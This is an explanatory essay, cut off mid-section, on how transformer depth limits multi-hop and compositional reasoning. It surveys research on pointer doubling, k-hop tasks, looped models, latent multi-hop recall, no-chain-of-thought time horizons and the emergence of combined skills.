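Imagine nine lockers, A to I, each containing a card naming the next one, except for I, which ends the chain. Finding the locker eight hops from A by following the cards takes eight lookups, each of which depends on the one before. A model that does one lookup per layer would need eight layers.

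However, a transformer layer can look in all the lockers at once, which allows a much faster method called pointer doubling. In each round, the model updates every locker's card by looking in the locker it names and copying what was written on the card there at the start of the round.

| | Length of jump | Card in A | Card in C | Card in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | B | D | F |
| After round 1 | 2 | C | E | G |
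| After round 2 | 4 | E | G | I |
| After round 3 | 8 | I | none | none |

In the third round, A's card names E and E's card names I, so A's new card names I, which is eight hops from A. Each further round doubles the number of hops covered, so ten rounds cover 1,024 hops and twenty cover about a million. Most of the work is wasted because the question was only about A, but a transformer processes every position anyway.

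The shortcut works only if steps can be combined before their starting point is known. For example, the model can work out the jump from E to I before it finds that the chain from A passes through E. Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, don't seem to allow this. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can't solve such problems, unless another widely accepted conjecture is false.

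### The k-hop experiment

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a similar chain, the *k*-hop induction task, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. The model starts from the last letter of a string and makes *k* hops. In each hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so the one-hop answer is *b*. The most recent *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the two-hop answer is *c*.

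They proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers can do this, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The width can stay the same however large *k* gets. Layer 1 records at each position which letter came before it, layer 2 finds the single hops, and each later layer doubles the number of hops covered. Eight hops take five layers, and a thousand take eleven.

They also proved that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k* when two conditions hold. The width times the number of attention heads must be well below *k*, and *k* must grow as a power of the text's length, no faster than its square root. The proof also assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which concerns computers that each hold a small part of a large network and exchange messages in rounds. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds they need to distinguish one large ring from two half its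 size grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the network's size. Such computers can simulate a transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, so a transformer that needed too few layers would refute the conjecture.

Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops to see whether the models would learn the shortcut. The strings were about 100 letters long and used a four-letter alphabet.

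| Layers | Longest chain the proof allows | Longest chain trained models handled well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hop | 1 hop |
| 3 | 3 hops | 2 hops |
| 4 | 7 hops | 4 hops |
| 5 | 15 hops | 8 hops |
| 6 | 31 hops | 16 hops, the longest tested |

Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow. The models with three to five layers still followed only about half to two-thirds as many hops as the proof allows. For any one chain length, most of the improvement came with a single added layer. A test using only eight-hop chains would have shown poor results up to four layers and good results from five.

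The attention patterns suggest that the models had learned something like pointer doubling. In a six-layer model working on 16 hops, layers 2 to 6 contained heads that matched jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops. This growth is similar to doubling, though not exact. A four-layer model got 61% of its answers wrong on the same task, and none of its heads after the second layer clearly matched a jump of any length.

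These models had only 0.4 to 1.2 million parameters. Their width of 128 was greater than the length of the text, so the lower bound does not apply to them. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer.

Width can weaken the theoretical limit too. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proved that two layers can tell whether a graph is one ring or two if the width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. The model gathers the whole graph into one token's list of numbers, and the part of the layer that processes each token separately then computes the answer. The proof lets that part compute any function, so it doesn't count the serial work done there. Still, current models store thousands of numbers per token, so we can learn little from the lower bound about chains of a few hundred hops.

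### From chains to maps

Merrill and Sabharwal extended the doubling idea from chains to graph connectivity, where the model doesn't know which way to go at each junction. Their transformer records, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most 2^ℓ links joins them, starting with ℓ = 0. To double the length, it checks every possible midpoint: *i* can reach *j* if *i* can reach some vertex *m* and *m* can reach *j*. Each doubling takes two layers, and preparation and reading out the answer take another 18. A graph with *n* vertices therefore needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It follows that *d* layers are enough for any graph with up to

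*n* = 2^((*d* − 20)/2)

vertices. With 40 layers, that is 2^10, or about a thousand vertices. With 60 layers, it is 2^20, or about a million. Increasing the depth by half makes the largest solvable map a thousand times bigger.

These figures count only depth. The construction also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end. That is about a billion tokens for a thousand vertices and 10^18 for a million. A context window of a million tokens has room for only 99 vertices, and 32 layers are enough for those, so adding more layers would not let a model handle larger graphs with this method. Sanford and colleagues have a more compact construction for undirected graphs, which takes just a list of the links as input but requires a model whose width grows with the graph.

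To compare depth with width in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles. They counted how many shuffles a model could follow with at least 95% accuracy and kept the best training run at each size. For models with 6 to 24 layers, the relationship between the number of layers *d* and the number of shuffles *n* was close to

*d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

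Doubling the length of the series took about five more layers. The fitted line gives about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion numbers per token to match the 24-layer one.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Even if some setting of the parameters provably solves a problem, training may not find it. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined this gap with a simplified transformer whose reach triples at each layer, because each layer can join three known stretches of path. They proved that *L* layers can solve connectivity if no two connected vertices are more than 3^*L* links apart. If the attention weights can't be negative, this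 limit is exact, because for any such weights the model fails on some graph with connected vertices 3^*L* + 1 links apart.

Two layers should therefore handle distances of up to nine links. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But when tested on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, where the greatest distance is nine links, the models got almost none completely right. They had learned to treat two vertices as connected if both had many links, a shortcut that works on most random graphs but fails on chains.

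Ye and colleagues traced the problem to training graphs that were beyond the model's reach. In the simplified model, these graphs push the parameters towards the shortcut, while graphs within reach push them towards the real method. When the researchers trained only on graphs within reach, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the real method.

This could turn a modest gain in depth into a sudden gain in ability. With the training data unchanged, one more layer could give the model enough depth for most of the graphs, and it might then learn the method instead of the shortcut. The evidence is mixed, however. When Ye and colleagues added layers to their ordinary transformers without changing the data, the models still failed on the chains.

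### Writing steps down

Chain of thought gets around the depth limit by feeding each written token back into the first layer. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 60,000 layers in sequence. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a transformer can simulate any computer program if it writes enough steps, with the number of steps growing as a power of the program's running time.

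Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can still solve only problems in TC0. Written steps can also be less efficient than extra layers for following a chain. According to Sanford and colleagues, a one-layer transformer has to write at least *k* tokens to make *k* hops, unless it is very wide. A thousand hops would take at least a thousand tokens, whereas pointer doubling needs eleven layers and no written steps. Sanford and colleagues leave open how deeper models that write their steps would compare.

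Each token also carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while the list of numbers that produced it may have thousands of entries. The model must therefore spread a complicated intermediate result over many tokens before its lower layers can use it.

Once a model can write as many steps as it needs, success depends on how long it can run, how much of its working it can use, and how accurate each step is. A model that follows a 1,000-hop chain and writes out each hop in 20 tokens needs 20,000 sequential forward passes and room for 20,000 tokens in its context. If it never corrects a mistake, its chance of reaching the right answer is *p*^1000, where *p* is its accuracy per hop. That chance rises steeply as *p* approaches 1, whereas a single forward pass puts a hard limit on the number of hops.

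The number of layers still matters, because a model that can do more in one forward pass needs fewer written steps. If it reliably made four hops at a time, it would write 250 results instead of 1,000. To succeed half the time, it would need to get 99.72% of them right, rather than 99.93%. Greater internal depth can therefore improve success on long tasks even if the model could already write out every step.

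### Running the same layers again

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token, feeding the output of each run into the next. A four-layer block that runs eight times gives 32 layers in sequence with no extra parameters.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models of this kind to follow chains of relations, such as "the employer of the sister of" someone, using facts stored in the weights. They lengthened the chains by one hop each time a model reached 95% accuracy on unseen chains of the current length. Models with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and models with seven or eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops.

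That is roughly two layers per hop, whereas each extra layer doubled the number of hops in the *k*-hop experiment. A likely reason is that combining two relations in advance requires computing the result for all 200 people or things in the data, which is much harder than combining two pointers. How much an extra layer adds to compositional depth therefore depends heavily on the task.

Looped models can also run more loops than they were trained with. With extra loops, the model trained with six loops reached 17 hops and the one trained with eight reached 24. Models trained with four or fewer did not improve. Too many loops made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. As a model kept looping, the correct answer's lead in score over the strongest wrong answer first grew and then shrank. This lead was smaller on longer chains, so extra loops could help less. Looping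 removed the fixed limit on depth, but errors still limited how many hops the models could handle.

Reasoning depth also increased unevenly during training. A model trained with a varying number of loops took more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four hops, then needed very few more to reach 19. Kohli and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lay in finding the rule for combining facts. Once the model had the rule, it could apply it repeatedly. The range of loops stayed the same throughout training, so the sudden gain came from learning to use the available depth.

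### How deep current models are

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer with *L* layers, a width of *d* and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and about 131,000 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 sequential operations. Doubling the width adds less than 5% to the total, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

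Depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. Among those that use chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none deeper than 17,000 operations, and they estimate that commercial models with secret designs are probably no more than twice as deep. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the large gains in reasoning since GPT-4 can't have come mainly from deeper forward passes. They more likely came from longer written reasoning and better use of existing layers.

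A change of design could increase depth much faster. Running the whole 60-layer model eight times per token would raise its depth from 5,160 to about 41,000. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into the first layer instead of writing a token, and a thousand such steps would bring the total to about 5 million. Sheffield and colleagues worry about this mainly because people could no longer follow the reasoning by reading it. But a single new model could also meet the depth requirements of many tasks at once, after years in which depth had barely changed.

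Estimates of a model's depth can depend on whether people can interpret its intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines many tokens together over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 operations if people can't interpret what passes from one step to the next, which is 28.6 times the figure for a comparable standard model. If people can interpret it, the ratio is only 1.1. The larger figure is more relevant to how many dependent steps the model can carry out, because the serial work takes place whether or not anyone can read it. This figure is still an upper bound, and the looped models' trouble with overthinking suggests that a model may be able to use much less depth than its design allows.

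## What language models can compose without writing steps down

To find out how much of its depth a model uses, researchers ask it multi-hop questions and have it answer immediately, without writing out steps. They call this latent or implicit multi-hop reasoning. A single-token answer has to come from one forward pass. In most of the experiments, each hop is a fact the model learned during training, such as who someone's spouse is, so the model has to retrieve the facts from its parameters before it can combine them.

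### Two facts in one forward pass

The answer to "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" is radon, because Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86. A model that can write steps down may start with "Tesla died at 86", which leaves one easy lookup.

A model that has to answer at once must do both lookups in one pass through its layers. The lowest layers combine the words of the question, so that a later position holds something like "age at death of Nikola Tesla". A higher layer turns this into 86, a layer above that combines 86 with "atomic number" to get radon, and the top layers turn radon into an output token. If the model never learned Tesla's age at death as a fact, the first lookup takes more steps. The model has to find the years 1856 and 1943, subtract, and take off one more year because he died in January, before his July birthday.

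*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why the order of the layers matters. Transformers seem to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If "Tesla died at 86" is stored in layer 20 and "element 86 is radon" in layer 10, the forward pass has already left layer 10 by the time 86 appears. The model then can't name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, although it has stored both facts. Training can't simply put every fact in the right layer, because different questions use the same fact at different steps. Tesla's age at death is the first step in the radon question but the second in "How old was the inventor of the Tesla coil when he died?"

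If each fact sat in one randomly chosen layer, two facts would be in the right order half the time. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because a model may store some facts more than once. With two copies of each fact at random depths, at least one pair would be in the right order 83% of the time, and with three copies, 95%. With single copies, a chain of three facts would be in the right order one time in six, and a chain of four one time in 24.

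There is some evidence that real models run out of layers in this way. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that pretrained models had failed. The researchers copied the internal numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This recovered the right answer in up to 66% of the failed cases, which suggests that the first lookup had often finished too late for the remaining layers to do the second.

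### Why stored facts don't allow doubling

Pointer doubling worked in the locker puzzle because every card was in the text, so the model could combine later hops before reaching them. A fact stored in the parameters has no position in the text. The model can retrieve "Element 86 is radon" only when some position already holds 86, so the second lookup can't start until the first has produced that number.

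A combined table that maps a million people directly to elements would be too large for any token to carry through a forward pass. The ages at death alone take about 7 million bits, while a list of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds about 131,000. The table would have to be in the parameters already, in which case the model has learned the two-hop answers themselves and isn't combining anything.

This problem doesn't arise when the facts are in the prompt. As Balesni and colleagues point out, attention can then reach both facts at once, without first retrieving either from the parameters. The logarithmic depth of the *k*-hop experiment therefore doesn't carry over to stored knowledge, where a chain of *k* facts seems to need a number of layers proportional to *k*.

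### How much training an extra hop takes

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured what it takes for a model to learn to chain two, three or four stored facts. They invented a world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and arranged the people in five tiers. For every relation, each person had one randomly chosen partner in the next tier. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model from scratch on all the single facts and some of the possible questions of the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions it had not seen.

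After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly, but it learned almost nothing from the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions.

| Training questions | New three-hop questions | New four-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 million | more than exist | 6.3% |
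| 2 million | more than exist | 100% |

The model needed 10 times as many questions for three hops as for two, and 100 times as many for four. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20. Yao and colleagues call this exponential growth, although three chain lengths are little evidence for the shape of a curve. In the larger world, the share of all possible questions that the model needed fell from 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four, because the number of possible questions grew 20-fold with each hop.

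Doubling the number of four-hop questions from 1 million to 2 million raised accuracy from 6.3% to 100%. A developer who stopped at 1 million would have had little reason to expect one more doubling to be enough. Each answer is a single name, so the jump can't come from requiring many tokens to be right at once.

To find out why four-hop questions needed extra data, Yao and colleagues kept the four-hop chains but allowed only one possible relation in each of the first two places. The model then learned the task from the original 20,000 questions. The chains still had four facts, so the extra data must have been needed because of the number of different relation combinations. Using larger models didn't reduce the data requirement much. In the smaller world, models with up to 770 million parameters needed the same amount of data as the smallest one.

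Teaching the hops in order greatly reduced the training data the model needed. When the curriculum started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, the model mastered four hops with 5 times the original number of four-hop questions instead of 100 times. Including the easier questions, the curriculum used 232,000 questions instead of 2 million. When the same easier questions were mixed in from the start, the model still needed the 100-fold increase in four-hop questions, so most of the gain came from the order. Yao and colleagues found that the layers for the first lookup formed early in the curriculum and that later stages built on them.

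### From hops to layers

The researchers then looked inside a trained four-hop model. For each question, they found another whose chain differed at one intermediate person. They copied the numbers the model computed at the last position in one layer from the second question into the same layer of the first, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Changing the first intermediate person had the most effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect in still higher layers. The model evidently followed the chain one person at a time, from lower layers to higher ones.

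A preliminary experiment with shallower models is consistent with this. It used the smaller world and, for each chain length, enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Two hops needed three layers, three hops needed four, and four hops needed four or five. Again, most of the improvement at each chain length came within one or two layers.

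Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth. In their questions the relations come before the person's name, so the positions that hold the relations can't use the name. The last four positions have to receive everything about the chain of relations through attention. In a model with *L* layers, *H* attention heads per layer, *d* numbers per token and *p* bits per number, these positions can receive at most 4*LHdp* bits. For an awkward choice of relations, chains of length *k* produce at least 1.5^*k* different mappings from people to people, and telling these apart takes more than *k*/2 bits. It follows that

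*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

The required depth therefore grows linearly with the number of hops in the worst case, as long as *k* is at least two less than the number of people. Other sets of relations may allow shortcuts. The proof also assumes that attention patterns don't depend on the person in the question. Yao and colleagues find this reasonable because they see no obvious way that such dependence would help, but nobody has shown that the bound holds without this assumption.

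The bound is also very weak at realistic sizes. For the paper's own model, with 12 heads, 768 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, the bound doesn't require a second layer until the chain is about 1.2 million hops long. The reason to expect roughly one layer per hop is therefore the experiments, not the theorem.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Questions about the real world can make a model look better at composition than it is. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model can answer "Yoko Ono" without identifying John Lennon as the performer, because many web pages mention her and the song together. The training text may also have contained the two-hop answer.

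Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to rule out both routes. They made up 693 chains in which one person is married to another, who was born in some city, and put the two facts in separate training documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and wrote every question in 30 different ways to make sure the models learned the facts and not just the wording.

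All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, their accuracy on the 243 test chains was no better than chance.

The wrong layer order can't explain this alone, because about half the questions would still be answerable. Balesni and colleagues tried to correct the order in Llama 3 by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the middle ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also trained the model directly to produce the intermediate person inside layer 10, which didn't help because what it learned didn't extend to new chains.

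They suspect a mismatch in how the model represents the intermediate person. The model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", but to use Hay as an input when it learns where Hay was born. If these two internal forms differ, the second lookup can't use the result of the first. Writing the name down removes the problem because the model then reads it as an ordinary input token.

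Two changes to the set-up gave better results. The models could combine new facts above chance if both were in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 could be asked when that language came out. Over 63 kinds of question, it recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but got only about 20% of the combined questions right, less than a third of what its knowledge would have allowed. This is still good evidence of real composition, because no document could have linked the fictional person to the answer.

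### What a model has seen combined

Balesni and colleagues could not control the whole training text, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues did in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. The training text contained single facts about everyone, but included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one of two groups.

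A baseline model answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly. If two-hop questions were just two independent steps, *p*^2 would predict 94% accuracy, but the model got only 1% right. Increasing its size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. Poor accuracy on individual facts therefore can't explain the failure.

Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding to the training text. The best raised two-hop accuracy for the first group to 76%, measured on people left out of the later question training, but none got the second group above about 2%. Three-hop accuracy was also at chance for everyone. The models probably learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

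Statements that named the intermediate person, when used alone, left two-hop accuracy at about 2%, while statements that omitted the person raised it to 54% or more. When text spells out every link, the model may not learn to make the link itself.

Venuto and Venuto show that training can close the gap. They trained an eight-layer model on a small artificial world in which 5% of the facts never appeared in any two-hop example. At first, the model failed on questions that combined those facts. They then also presented single facts with a placeholder token that moved each fact to the position where the second hop occurs in a two-hop question. After long training, the model learned to combine the held-out facts, without any change to its architecture or any two-hop examples containing them.

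This worked only if ordinary facts, which did appear in two-hop examples, also had the new format. When only some of the held-out facts had it, the model generalised only partly. The experiment covers two hops in an artificial language, so the method may not work on normal text. Still, a model that performs at chance has not necessarily reached a hard limit. This one already had enough depth, and could use it once the training data presented the same facts differently.

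### Do pretrained models go hop by hop?

In small models trained on a single task, each reasoning hop seems to have its own layers. The evidence that large pretrained models work the same way is weak. If they did, a model's depth would set a clear threshold for how many hops it can do, and one could almost calculate that number from the depth.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied real-world questions of up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's activations from one position and layer into a separate prompt meant to make the model describe them in words, and noted the first layer at which each person or place in the chain became readable. For two-hop questions, the intermediate entity came before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, the intermediate entity became readable at about layer 5, at the position where the question names its subject,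 and the answer at about layer 10, at the end of the question. But for four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, before the first intermediate entity at about layer 6.

A strict hop-by-hop computation can't produce the fourth result before the first. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers retrieve many things loosely related to the question as a whole, and that attention in the upper layers selects the answer. For example, a four-hop question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, so one of them may appear early even if the model hasn't worked through the earlier hops. When the researchers disturbed these early signals in GPT-J, the probability of the right answer fell, especially on longer chains. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, the stronger model. So part of what looks like composition may be informed guessing, at least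 in weaker models.

Another test for a depth threshold is whether harder chains use more layers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies that found no sign of this. Csordás and colleagues reported that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less than the first, and found no evidence that later layers combine intermediate results. Hu and colleagues found no systematic link between difficulty and the depth a model uses. Both studies averaged over many output tokens, which could hide a difference at the one token where the reasoning takes place.

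Curth and colleagues tested models on stories about family relations that required 2 to 10 hops and a one-word answer. The prompt contained the facts, so the task tested composition without recall. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning, answers to short chains became readable several layers before answers to long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The pretrained models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain was longer.

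The pattern was clearer after further training on the task, especially when that training could change every parameter. But the models that had learned to spread the work over most of their layers did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, while more lightly trained models could still handle them. Curth and colleagues suggest that the first group had no spare layers for longer stories. That would be a real depth limit, but one caused by how the models had learned to use their layers. The longest stories may also contain structural shortcuts, which makes the lightly trained models' success harder to interpret.

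### Steps or a slope

Fairly large models can still fail at very simple composition. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. One test listed three people with their birth years, linked three more people to them with statements such as "Anna was born in the same year as Ben", and then asked for Anna's birth year. Almost every model scored within 5 points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements.

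A model would score 50% if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. The facts were in the prompt, where composition should be easier, so the layers are unlikely to have been the obstacle. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any training to follow instructions or reason, and recommends including simple two-hop examples much earlier in training. The result shows how slowly the skill emerges from ordinary text. It doesn't estimate the ability of commercial models, which have had far more training of every kind.

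Ward, Gould and Woodruff made the broadest measurement of what language models can do without writing steps down, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the time a human needs, and used it to find the human time at which the success rate falls to 50%.

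GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed for each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could do without writing steps down what took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

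The human times are partly estimates by another AI model, and some questions mostly test recall. Ward and colleagues also dropped questions that o3-mini never solved in eight attempts. If those were mainly long, hard questions, the horizon may be slightly too long. But models trained to reason in writing may fall short of their ability when forced to answer immediately, so the researchers regard their figures as a lower bound.

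Their work extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author. Estimates of the doubling time from different projects needn't agree, because the pace depends on the questions. Even within this suite, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days between subjects. Focusing on a fast-moving subject will give a shorter doubling time than averaging over many, and starting with more recent models may too, if progress has sped up. The differing estimates would then both be correct, but they wouldn't measure how fast latent reasoning improves in general.

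Written reasoning has improved about twice as fast as reasoning without written steps. Ward and colleagues compare their result with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their steps. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and they attribute the divergence to gains from written reasoning.

So is the growth a series of steps or a slope? For a single kind of chain in a small model, it looks like a step, as in the jump from 6.3% to 100%. Pretrained models answering real questions look much more like a slope. Liu and colleagues' counts make it possible to calculate how often a model got the whole question right when it knew every fact in the chain:

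| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Neither model's success collapses at a particular chain length, and the better model succeeds more often at every length. Shortcuts and lucky guesses probably raise all these figures, perhaps most for the longest chains. But success would also decline gradually if each combination of facts had its own threshold, depending on where the model stores the facts and how often it has seen them combined. A better model would pass more of these thresholds, so average success would rise smoothly as models improve.

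The yearly doubling of the horizon is consistent with this, though it can't rule out larger jumps. The estimate covers only fourteen models, its confidence interval is wide, and averaging over 43 benchmarks would hide a sudden gain in any one of them. Such a gain is most likely when the same obstacle blocks a whole class of combinations. In Venuto and Venuto's artificial world, every held-out fact had the same gap in its training, and one change of format made all of them usable.

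## When several skills must be present at once

Some tasks need several skills that don't depend on one another, unlike a multi-hop question, where each lookup needs the result of the one before. To translate a contract from Polish into English, for example, a translator must know Polish, English and some contract law. Someone who knows both languages perfectly but no law will still get it wrong, so a learner can gain most of the skills a task requires without becoming able to do it.

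Lacking a skill also differs from making the occasional slips that *p*^*n* describes, because a system may recover from a slip by trying again but will fail every time if it lacks the skill.

### Waiting for the last skill

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe this with a simple model. At each training step, a system has probability *p* of learning any given skill it still lacks. (Here *p* is a chance of learning, not step accuracy.) It learns each skill independently of the others and never forgets one. After *t* steps it still lacks a particular skill with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, so it has all *n* skills with probability

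*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

Solving for *t* gives the number of steps it takes to reach a chosen *P*:

*t* = ln(1 − *P*^(1/*n*)) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01, the results are:

| Skills needed | Step at 10% success | Step at 50% success | Step at 90% success | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 296 |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 306 |

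Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when a task combines more skills. Measured in training steps, though, the rise in success takes slightly longer for 100 skills than for one. It looks sudden because the wait before it is so long. After 200 steps, the system has learned about 87% of the skills, but its chance of having all 100 is less than one in a million. Reaching 90% success takes 22 times as long as reaching 10% when the task needs one skill, but only 1.8 times as long when it needs 100. On the logarithmic axis that researchers usually use for training or scale, the rise for 100 skills is therefore about a fifth as wide as the rise for one.

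When *n* is large, success depends only on the expected number of missing skills, *n*(1 − *p*)^*t*. Success rises from 10% to 90% as that number falls about 22-fold, the same factor as for step errors. The number halves every 69 steps, so doubling the number of skills a task needs delays success by only 69 steps. A system that reaches an even chance of success at ten-skill tasks after 269 steps reaches it at thousand-skill tasks 455 steps later. This is why Okawa and colleagues expect an explosion of capabilities once a model has learned many basic skills.

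The result depends heavily on all the skills being equally hard. If one of the 100 skills takes ten times as long to learn as the rest, success rises from 10% at about step 435 to 90% at about step 2,300. The rise is gradual because the curve mostly follows the chance of having learned that one skill.

### A late colour in an image model

Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from random static. Each image showed one object, which was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. Of the eight combinations, the training data included the large red circle and the three that differed from it in one property. The small blue triangle was the only combination that differed from every training example in at least two properties.

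Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that an image had the right shape, colour and size, and the researchers multiplied them to get a score. By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it strongly favoured red until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, it began to use blue in new combinations that differed from the training data in one property. It drew small blue triangles only around the 40th, when their score rose suddenly. Averaging the three probabilities instead made the progress look smooth, because a small red triangle would still score about two-thirds.

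The experiment supports the claim that one missing skill can hold back a combination. It fits the coin-flip model less well, because colour alone caused most of the delay. The trained model also took twice as long to use blue for small triangles as it did for other new combinations, so learning a skill in one setting didn't make it available in every setting.

The choice of training examples also mattered. In another run, one property value appeared only in small blue triangles. The model then drew triangles when it should have drawn circles, and further training on the missing combinations either failed to correct the mistake or overwrote what the model had learned. A test on photographs of celebrities, using gender, smiling and hair colour, only partly reproduced the order of learning. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

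### Why more scale might mean larger combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, expect more gradual improvement. They describe a network that links each short text to every skill needed to understand it. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". To work out who "they" refers to, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

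Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", test whether a model understands each text. The model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts linked to that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts linked to both.

The theory connects these success rates to loss through the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

*L* = 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

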